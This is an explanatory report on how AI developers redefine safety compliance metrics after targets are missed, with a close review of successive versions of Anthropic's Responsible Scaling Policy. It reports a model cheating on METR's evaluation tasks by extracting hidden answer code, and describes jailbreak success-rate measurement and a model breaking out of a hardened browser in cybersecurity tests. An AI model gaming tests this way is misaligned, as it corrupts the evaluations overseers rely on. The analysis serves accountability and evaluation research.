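# Redefinition of compliance metrics when AI safety targets are missed

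## Safety targets, the metrics behind them, and what counts as a redefinition

Developers of advanced AI models and the governments that regulate them set safety targets, which are levels they have said they will reach or stay below, or work they have said they will deliver by a date. Judging whether a target has been met requires a compliance metric, which consists of a measure, its scope and its method. When a target is at risk, the organisation that set it can do more work, accept the miss, or change the metric. In this report, a redefinition is a change to the metric made once the target is at risk or missed. It can change what the metric measures, which cases it covers, how and when measurements are taken, where the limit lies, or how a measurement is turned into a verdict. Some redefinitions fix a bad measure, and others let the organisation avoid a result it did not want.

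Many of the targets appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to state which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers usually publish the test results that bear on these targets in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its safety tests and decisions.

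### Kinds of target

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces many of these thresholds. For example, in the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

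A safeguard standard is the set of protections that a framework requires once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) calls these standards AI Safety Levels, after laboratory biosafety levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) required the company to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and expensive for states to do so.

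Other targets are narrower. Magic, a developer of coding models, set a benchmark limit. Once one of its models passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the company would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development. Anthropic's 2023 policy set an evaluation schedule, with tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better techniques) and also every three months. Some targets are dated goals, such as the pledge by sixteen companies in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France early the next year. Others are legal deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable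 schedule" that the developer specifies.

Some of these targets are much easier to dispute than others. Anyone can check whether a company published a document by February, but deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice takes judgement, so a developer that wants a favourable answer may be able to reach one without changing the metric.

### Who writes the targets and who judges them

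METR came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one, in September of that year. Six companies then published safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023.

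The Seoul commitments turned a practice of a few firms into something close to an industry norm. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each company undertakes to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to say how it will keep risks below them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model. The two provisions most relevant to redefinition are that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that companies will explain any changes to their approach in public updates, "including their reasons". Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published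 frameworks.

Developers still made the safety judgments themselves. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence, but the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision and could do so without the group's participation. The board could reverse that decision. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide whether a model is fit to deploy; at Cohere, the chief scientist decides. Anthropic describes its 2026 roadmap as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*).

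In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical essay that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, Gallagher argues that safety rules will weaken over time when the firm that profits from a release also defines "safe enough". She makes the same argument about SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies to publish and follow frameworks but let them decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. This may change, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* in November 2026 that California had proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories, though the monitors are still only a proposal.

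The frameworks' wording also makes them hard to check from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54% on the assessment's scale, three times the current median. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a new framework covering the whole life of a model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

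### The six elements of a metric

Every compliance metric has six elements:

- the object measured, which is the thing in the world that the number stands for;
- the scope, meaning the models, deployments, attackers or events that count;
- the method of measuring;
- the threshold, or limit;
- the timing;
- the decision rule, which turns a measurement into a verdict and settles who bears the burden of proof.

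One of the few numerical thresholds in Anthropic's 2023 policy shows all six. The object was a model's ability to replicate itself without human help. The scope covered a model at any stage of training and any version that someone could make from it for less than 1% of the training cost. The method was to test the model on a listed set of tasks, using the company's best techniques for drawing out its abilities. The threshold was a 50% success rate across the tasks, and the timing followed the evaluation schedule described above. The decision rule was to pause training if a model passed the threshold before the ASL-3 protections were ready, and then to analyse whether the warning was real.

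An invented example shows how a developer could change each element. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that completes more than 20 of 100 simulated network break-ins. Its testers try every version the company offers, allow ten attempts at each break-in, and finish before release. A model that exceeds the limit stays unreleased until its safeguards pass a separate review. The newest model completes 26 break-ins. In each row of the table, the company changes one element and keeps the other five the same.

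| Element | Original rule | Changed rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Break-ins completed | Break-ins that also end in stolen data | Score of 14, a pass |
| Scope | Every version on offer | The chat version only, without the version that runs code | Score of 11, a pass |
| Method | Ten attempts per break-in | One attempt per break-in | Score of 9, a pass |
| Threshold | 20 | 30 | Score of 26, a pass |
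| Timing | Test before release | Test within 90 days after release | No result due yet, so release goes ahead |
| Decision rule | Above 20, no release until safeguards pass review | Above 20, no release if reviewers prove that real attackers would benefit | Score of 26, no proof, so release goes ahead |

The model is the same in every row. Only a change of threshold alters the limit of 20, the number that most readers remember. A company that changes the object, the scope or the method can keep advertising that limit, and anyone who compares the new score with last year's will mistake the difference for progress. Changing the method alone can have a large effect. For example, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

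There is also a reasonable argument for each change in the table. For example, stolen data may be the harm that matters, and a real defender may lock an intruder out after the first failure. So knowing which element a company changed is not enough to tell whether the change was a correction.

In real frameworks, the object often depends on a less visible choice of baseline. Most definitions of dangerous ability concern how much a model adds to what people could already do. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured this against search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". The second version of OpenAI's framework fixes the baseline at the tools available in 2021. If either company substituted today's tools, the same model would appear to add less, even though no published threshold had changed. A similar choice is whether to score a model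 with or without its safeguards. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to run the same tests before and after adding protections, and to release a model only if the second score was "medium" or lower.

The decision rule is easy to overlook because it seldom contains a number. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below its danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model already judged to be safely below that threshold. Anyone who suspects otherwise then bears the burden of proof.

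### Failing, waiving and reading narrowly

A missed target is a plain failure if the metric stays the same. The Seoul signatories had promised safety frameworks by the summit in France, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one in late 2025, including four of the original sixteen: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The deadline and the promise had not changed, so anyone could record the miss. IBM's case is less clear because it had summarised its existing governance practices. METR did not count this summary as a safety framework, but a more lenient judge might have.

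A waiver suspends a rule for a particular situation, and the suspension can end. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a waiver if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, were close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. The company could then envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, and would present the case publicly as far as possible. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic permanently removed its commitment to pause training, which changed the decision rule for every later model.

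Redefinition is hardest to distinguish from narrow reading, in which a developer leaves the text unchanged and maintains that an unclear rule does not cover the case at hand. OpenAI took this position over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, and xAI did so when it exempted a coding model from its limit on dishonest answers. Gallagher distinguishes between evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and classifies the OpenAI case as evading and the xAI case as ignoring. Only changing the rules counts as redefinition here, but a narrow reading can become one if the developer writes it into the next version of its framework. The exemption is then part of the metric's scope, and later models will pass without anyone having to argue for it.

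### Five questions for telling correction from avoidance

Since the same edit can serve either purpose, the circumstances of a change have to carry most of the weight. Later sections put five questions to each case:

1. Was the change made before the result was known?
2. Did it make passing easier?
3. Was it disclosed, with reasons?
4. Was the old measure still reported?
5. Who approved it?

Timing matters because someone who has seen a result can choose a rule that gives the verdict they want. But knowledge of a result is a matter of degree. In 2023 both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to forecasting the abilities of future models, so a developer may well expect, months before any formal test, that a model will cross a threshold. Outsiders often see no results until the system card is published, and they can rarely tell when the developer began to expect this.

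A stricter rule seldom raises suspicion, regardless of when a company introduces it. Someone can settle whether a change made passing easier by applying the old and new rules to the same model. Without those results, a reader has to judge from the wording, which is difficult when a company revises several elements at once and makes some of them stricter.

The Seoul text sets a modest standard of disclosing what changed and why. Anthropic keeps a public change log. OpenAI's 2023 procedure was more demanding in one respect, because anyone proposing a change had to summarise the evidence for and against it. That summary went to the company's advisory group, leadership and board, but OpenAI had no duty to publish it.

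The most useful safeguard for outside readers is for developers to keep reporting results under the old measure, so that readers can compare the verdicts under both measures. Developers have promised this safeguard least. The clauses on updates that METR reproduces from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic variously provide for logs, reviews and approvals, but none requires the company to keep publishing results under a measure it has replaced.

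Companies almost always approve changes internally. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At G42, the executive leadership committee approves changes, and at Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews them. Magic's board must consult external security and safety advisers before it raises a threshold, but the advisers have no vote.

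No single answer is decisive, as one clause in Anthropic's first policy shows. If a model triggered a warning test, the company would pause training and investigate. If it then found the test "overly conservative" and the model safely below the danger level, it would write new tests, amend the policy with the board's approval, and resume training. Such a change would come after the result and make passing easier, so on the first two questions it looks like avoidance. But the company had announced the procedure in advance, and some false alarms were to be expected because it had deliberately set its tests to trigger early. Whether a particular use of the clause was a correction would depend on the analysis used to judge the test "overly conservative", which the clause did not require the company to publish.

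## How a changed measure turns a miss into a pass

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Economists and social scientists had worked out much of how measures fail well before AI developers began setting safety targets. In 1971 the UK's monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. He concluded that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

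The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. He presented it in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but it covered a wide range of institutions. Soviet nail factories made only the largest nails when planners judged them by weight, and only the smallest when planners judged them by number. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that a better score on that test was the agreed goal.

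Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four:

- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate who scores two points above average on the measure will on average be only one point above average on the goal.
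- **Extremal.** The relationship between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range and breaks down outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

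In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

### Moving the measure instead of the behaviour

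Most of these examples are gaming, in which people change what they do to score well. Redefinition changes the measure instead. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, a regulator that cannot observe the true goal accepts a state of the world *s* whenever a measure *M*(*s*) reaches a limit *c*. A factory that switches to heavier nails has changed *s*. When a developer redefines its metric, it replaces *M* or *c* but leaves *s* unchanged, so its model is as dangerous as before.

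Manheim and Garrabrant's closest category is metric manipulation, a type of causal failure in which the regulator sets the measure directly and affects nothing else. In their example, a teacher changes pupils' grades, which adds nothing to what the pupils have learned. They note that this assumes the teacher is the regulator, and they treat a teacher who answers to someone else as a separate case. A developer with its own safety framework is in both positions, because it writes the measure and is also the one being assessed.

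Campbell recorded this behaviour alongside gaming. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police improved the crime figures, without needing any drop in crime, by recording fewer offences and downgrading others to less serious classes.

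*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) lists instrumentation among nine threats to a valid before-and-after comparison. Instrumentation occurs when a change in the measuring instrument, the observers or the scoring changes the results. Campbell used Germany's divorce law of 1900 to illustrate a separate threat, that a measure can change for reasons irrelevant to the problem it is meant to track. The law significantly changed the divorce rate, but Campbell thought it unlikely to have improved marital harmony and believed the rate had become a worse indicator of marital discord.

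A fresh test will often expose gaming, since a pupil who has memorised one set of answers will do badly on another. It will not expose a redefinition, because an auditor who applies the new rule correctly will get the same pass as the developer. To detect the change, the auditor needs the old rule, the old data and the date the rule changed.

### The arithmetic of scope

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor 90% of its internal AI workloads, the separate jobs its models carry out inside the company. It runs 1,000 workloads and monitors 700, so it misses the target with 70% coverage. To reach 90% without changing the measure, it would have to monitor another 200.

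The developer could instead classify 250 of the unmonitored workloads as "low-risk" and stop counting them. Coverage is then 700 out of 750, or 93.3%, and the developer has met its target without monitoring anything new. There are still 300 unmonitored workloads, but only 50 of them appear in the calculation. Excluding 223 would have been enough to meet the target.

The gain comes entirely from which workloads the developer removes. If it had removed 250 at random, about 175 would have been monitored, and coverage would have stayed at about 70%. An outside reader can therefore ask whether the low-risk category contains any monitored workloads. If it contains none, the developer may have defined the category to meet the target. But this is only a reason to look further, because a sensible security team monitors its riskiest workloads first, so the unmonitored ones tend to be low-risk anyway.

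To quantify the claim that the excluded workloads matter less, suppose each carries a fraction *w* of the risk of an ordinary workload. Risk-weighted coverage is then 700 / (750 + 250*w*), so the developer would have met a risk-weighted version of its 90% target only if *w* were at most one-ninth. If *w* were one-fifth, coverage would be 87.5%, still a miss. Calling the workloads "low-risk" gives outsiders nothing to check unless the developer also publishes an estimate of *w* and its reasons for it.

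The new category also makes future misses easier to avoid. When a new workload is hard to monitor, staff will have a reason to call it low-risk, much as police officers had a reason to record a serious crime as a lesser one.

### The arithmetic of method choice

A developer can also keep the scope the same and choose among test methods. Suppose a system is unsafe, but each test method has a 0.2 probability of passing it by mistake. If the developer has five independent methods and needs only one pass, the system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it passes at least one with probability of about 0.67.

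A reported pass is weaker evidence of safety when the developer can choose the test method after seeing the results. Suppose the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, and that a safe system passes any one method 90% of the time and an unsafe system 20% of the time. If the developer fixed a single method in advance, the probability that a passing system is safe is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the developer could pick from five methods with independent results, a safe system will almost certainly pass at least one, and an unsafe system will do so about 67% of the time. The probability that a passing system is safe is then roughly 1 / (1 + 0.67), or 60%, only a little above the initial 50%.

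| Independent methods available | Chance an unsafe system passes at least one | Probability that a system with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

Each method in the table is as accurate as before, but a reported pass is weaker evidence because the reader does not know how many other methods the developer could have reported. Under the same assumptions, a safe system has about a 0.05% chance of passing exactly one of the five methods, and an unsafe system has a 41% chance. If the developer published one pass and four failures, readers would therefore put the probability that the system is safe at about 0.1%, rather than the 60% they would estimate from the pass alone.

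Real test methods are not independent. They often share prompts, graders and software, and a system that passes one by deception may well pass another the same way, which weakens the effect of choosing among them. If all five methods always agreed, the choice would gain the developer nothing, and a system reported as passing would still have an 82% chance of being safe. If they all agreed half of the time and varied independently the other half, an unsafe system would have a 44% chance of passing at least one, and a system reported as passing would have about a 69% chance of being safe.

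A team that would accept a first pass but retests after a failure has the same inflated chance of reporting a false pass even if it acts in good faith. It may honestly believe that a fault in the test caused the failure, repair the test and rerun it until the model passes. The same applies to researchers who switch a clinical trial's main outcome after seeing the data, and to a bank that replaces its risk model while it is over a limit.

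### One system, several scores

Published evaluations show how much these choices can change a result. In June 2026, the evaluation non-profit METR tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

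The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
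|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks and about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer noted that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If a framework had set a limit of 60 hours, the model would have been well under it on METR's standard rule and over it on the other two.

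METR handled the problem about as well as an evaluator could. It had a standard rule before it tested the model, published all three figures, and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

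The standard rule of scoring a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable for testing whether a model can do the task as set. But it is not neutral for a safety assessment of what the model could do when nobody enforces the rules. The ability to find hidden source code is relevant to that assessment, and a zero for the attempt leaves it out.

Tests of a model's safeguards have the same difficulty. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers report its attack success rate, usually the proportion of harmful requests for which it worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. In their view, a comparison is meaningful when the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

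Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, failed the first condition. Their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and the rival method on 31%, but they sampled 392 answers to each request with their method (eight at each of 49 settings) and only one with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings. In another test, they used no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each request at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and got a success rate of 83%.

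A developer with a safety target has the opposite incentive. Making a single attempt per request gives the lowest rate, and the developer can report that rate truthfully, even though an attacker may be able to ask the same question many times.

The second condition fails when the judge, usually another AI model, makes different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet it flags 46% of the first system's answers as harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer that promised to stay below 50% would pass with the first system and miss with the second, although the two are equally unsafe.

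The choice of judge can matter just as much when the system stays the same. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked a small version of Llama 2 to answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. They then scored the answers in three ways, counting a request as a success if the chosen procedure found a successful answer to it:

- Searching for refusal phrases, and treating any answer without one as a success, gave a rate of 100%.
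- A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%.
- A language model that checked whether each answer was specific and convincing gave 50%.

The gap was even wider for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving harmful help.

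Neither judge is always stricter. Another attack, which wraps the request in science fiction, scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language-model judge. The lowest rate is not necessarily the most accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not establish which judge is wrong. Their study covers only three small open models, and they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

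Comparisons like these show how much room a developer has to choose, but not whether a particular developer chose a method for its result. A company that reports the 50% figure may have picked the judge because it is the best available, because its staff had always used it, or because the other two gave worse numbers, and the published rate would be the same in all three cases. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws don't reveal motive either, because they describe pressures on everyone who uses a measure. To establish motive, an investigator would need to know when the developer chose the method, which others it had tried, and what results it had seen by then.

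### When keeping the old measure misleads

Some measures should be replaced, and a developer that kept them would also mislead its readers. If evaluators calibrated a test on weak models, for example, its scores may be a poor guide to strong ones, as the extremal form of Goodhart's law predicts.

Test questions can also be invalid from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that only one would clearly make a model violate OpenAI's policy if it complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The original study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented this as a failure of the company's safeguards.

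A developer that missed a safety target on these prompts would be right to replace them, even though the change would follow a bad result and probably make passing easier. The case for the change would depend on the prompts themselves, which anyone could read. This is a strong reason to publish discarded test items, or at least to show them to an outside reviewer if publishing them would be dangerous.

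OpenAI replaced a test for a different reason in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The benchmark could no longer measure further improvement, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the vulnerabilities or their solutions during training. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and it found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities during the test.

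Newer vulnerabilities make the test harder for the model, which can help the developer. No score on the new benchmark could have been worse news than 100%, and a much lower score could have supported an argument that Astra was less dangerous than it had first appeared. The new test's difficulty therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI made the change in good faith. OpenAI's next actions are better evidence. It published the old score alongside its reason for doubting it, then announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It based that decision partly on expert-led assessments, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The main weakness is that OpenAI designed the replacement benchmark itself and included only 20 items, so each one counts for five percentage points.

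An honest correction can also make an organisation look worse. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, he also reformed their record-keeping, and reported petty thefts rose sharply. Campbell noted that Wilson had predicted the increase and had little choice but to reform the records, because resentful officers could otherwise have created an apparent crime wave by logging complaints they had previously ignored. Recorded homicides hardly changed, which fits Campbell's view that some measures are harder to manipulate than others.

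Even so, Campbell advised administrators to keep a partly flawed measure unchanged if changing it would make results impossible to compare over time. He also wanted them to use several measures with different weaknesses, and to let political opponents add their own. AI developers have less need than a police chief to choose between accuracy and comparability, because they can often run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results, which is called parallel reporting. This is less useful when models already score near the maximum on the old test, but the old score at least lets readers see what the developer is discarding and why.

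A correction may also be sound when an organisation adopts it but become unsound later. Early in the Vietnam War, the American and South Vietnamese militaries published unverifiable and implausibly large estimates of enemy casualties. Officials replaced these with a more conservative measure, the "body count", which included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge units by it. Campbell argued that this gave soldiers a new goal of producing bodies to count, and that the My Lai massacre was one of the consequences.

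## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compared version by version

Anthropic dates each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps a public change log, so anyone can compare the wording of successive versions and see whether each change came before or after a model release. The comparison does not show why Anthropic made a change. If Anthropic loosens a rule a week before a release, the rule may have stood in the way of that release, or the staff preparing the release may have been the first to apply the rule and notice a fault in it.

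Anthropic also writes the log itself, and some entries are thin. Anthropic's entry for version 3.0, the largest revision so far, is two sentences long and directs readers to a separate post. The nine versions that METR lists made these main changes to what Anthropic measures or promises:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Lengthens the testing interval from three months to six; replaces fixed tests with an argued case |
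| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance; adds capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; turns some safeguards into industry recommendations; adds risk reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the automated-research threshold |
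| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the automated-research threshold again; lets a risk report stop up to 30 days before publication |

Anthropic published the first four versions over about 20 months and the other five in less than five months.

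### Less frequent tests, and fewer fixed ones

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations late. Version 2.0, released that month, replaced the 2023 policy's three-month testing interval with "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made to a model after its main training. Anthropic said the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

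A test five months after the previous one is late under the old rule and on time under the new one. The company's reason is still plausible, since a team that has struggled with a deadline is well placed to know its drawbacks. But the log omits the late evaluations, so someone who read only the log would not learn that Anthropic lengthened the interval after failing to meet it.

Version 2.0 also removed the numerical threshold for self-replication that would have triggered ASL-3 protections. Anthropic replaced it with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities, which leads to further tests and faster preparation of safeguards but does not itself require those safeguards. The company said it no longer believed abilities at the original level called for ASL-3. The policy's changelog does not record how close any model had come to that level, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic was correcting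 an overcautious threshold or removing one it expected to cross.

The most far-reaching change was to the tests. The 2023 policy specified them in advance, and Anthropic had to amend the policy, with the board's approval, to replace them. Version 2.0 requires "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". This is stricter in one way, because the company has to argue that a model is safe even if no listed test has indicated danger. Version 2.0 also gives the company more discretion by dropping a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level, and a rule on how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

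As a result, Anthropic can replace a test without amending the policy. Comparing versions would have revealed such a change in 2023, but after October 2024 a reader has to look for it in the system cards.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described its protections for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It withdrew this promise in version 2.1, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Seven weeks later, on 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

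The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the same day in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He argued that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. An Anthropic employee called the claim false, because the policy specified capability thresholds for ASL-4 in weapons and in AI research, and said the company had tested Opus 4 against both before release. (The reply was itself a little loose. Anthropic's log entry for version 2.2 links that AI research threshold to the ASL-3 security standard.)

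Both sides were partly right, because a full definition of ASL-4 would cover the dangerous ability, the tests that show a model approaching it, and the protections required. Anthropic had published a description of the ability. Obsolete noted in an update that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the new policy did not include them in the promised detail. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic never clearly defined the protections.

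Lovely's charge that Anthropic backpedalled "quietly" is weaker, since the company recorded the change in its log and gave a reason. The timing is more awkward, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when it had good reason to think the promise would soon come due. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company had acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need ASL-3 protections.

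### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers that Anthropic must protect a model's weights from. Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The size of this change depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company met the standard, reproduces the new text. The list of attackers still includes "internal employees", but a footnote limits this to "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has lasting access, or who "can request time-limited access", counts as sophisticated. This definition is based on permissions rather than skill, so it could cover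 an ordinary engineer.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger that the standard addresses. The first danger was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this would cause a catastrophe only if large numbers of people had access to an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The second danger was AI that automates research. Here Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI systems themselves might carry out sabotage from inside, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

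The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed both reasons. He argued that other groups may steal a model because it is valuable, and that it could then spread widely. If AI can speed up AI research, a less careful developer that obtained the weights would also add to the risk. Criminal hackers, who remained on the list of attackers, commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access, so a company that does not defend against its own engineers may struggle to defend against criminals who impersonate them. Greenblatt guessed that the exclusion might cover a high proportion of technical staff. Anthropic's argument depends on the number being small, so publishing a figure would have done much to settle that part of the dispute.

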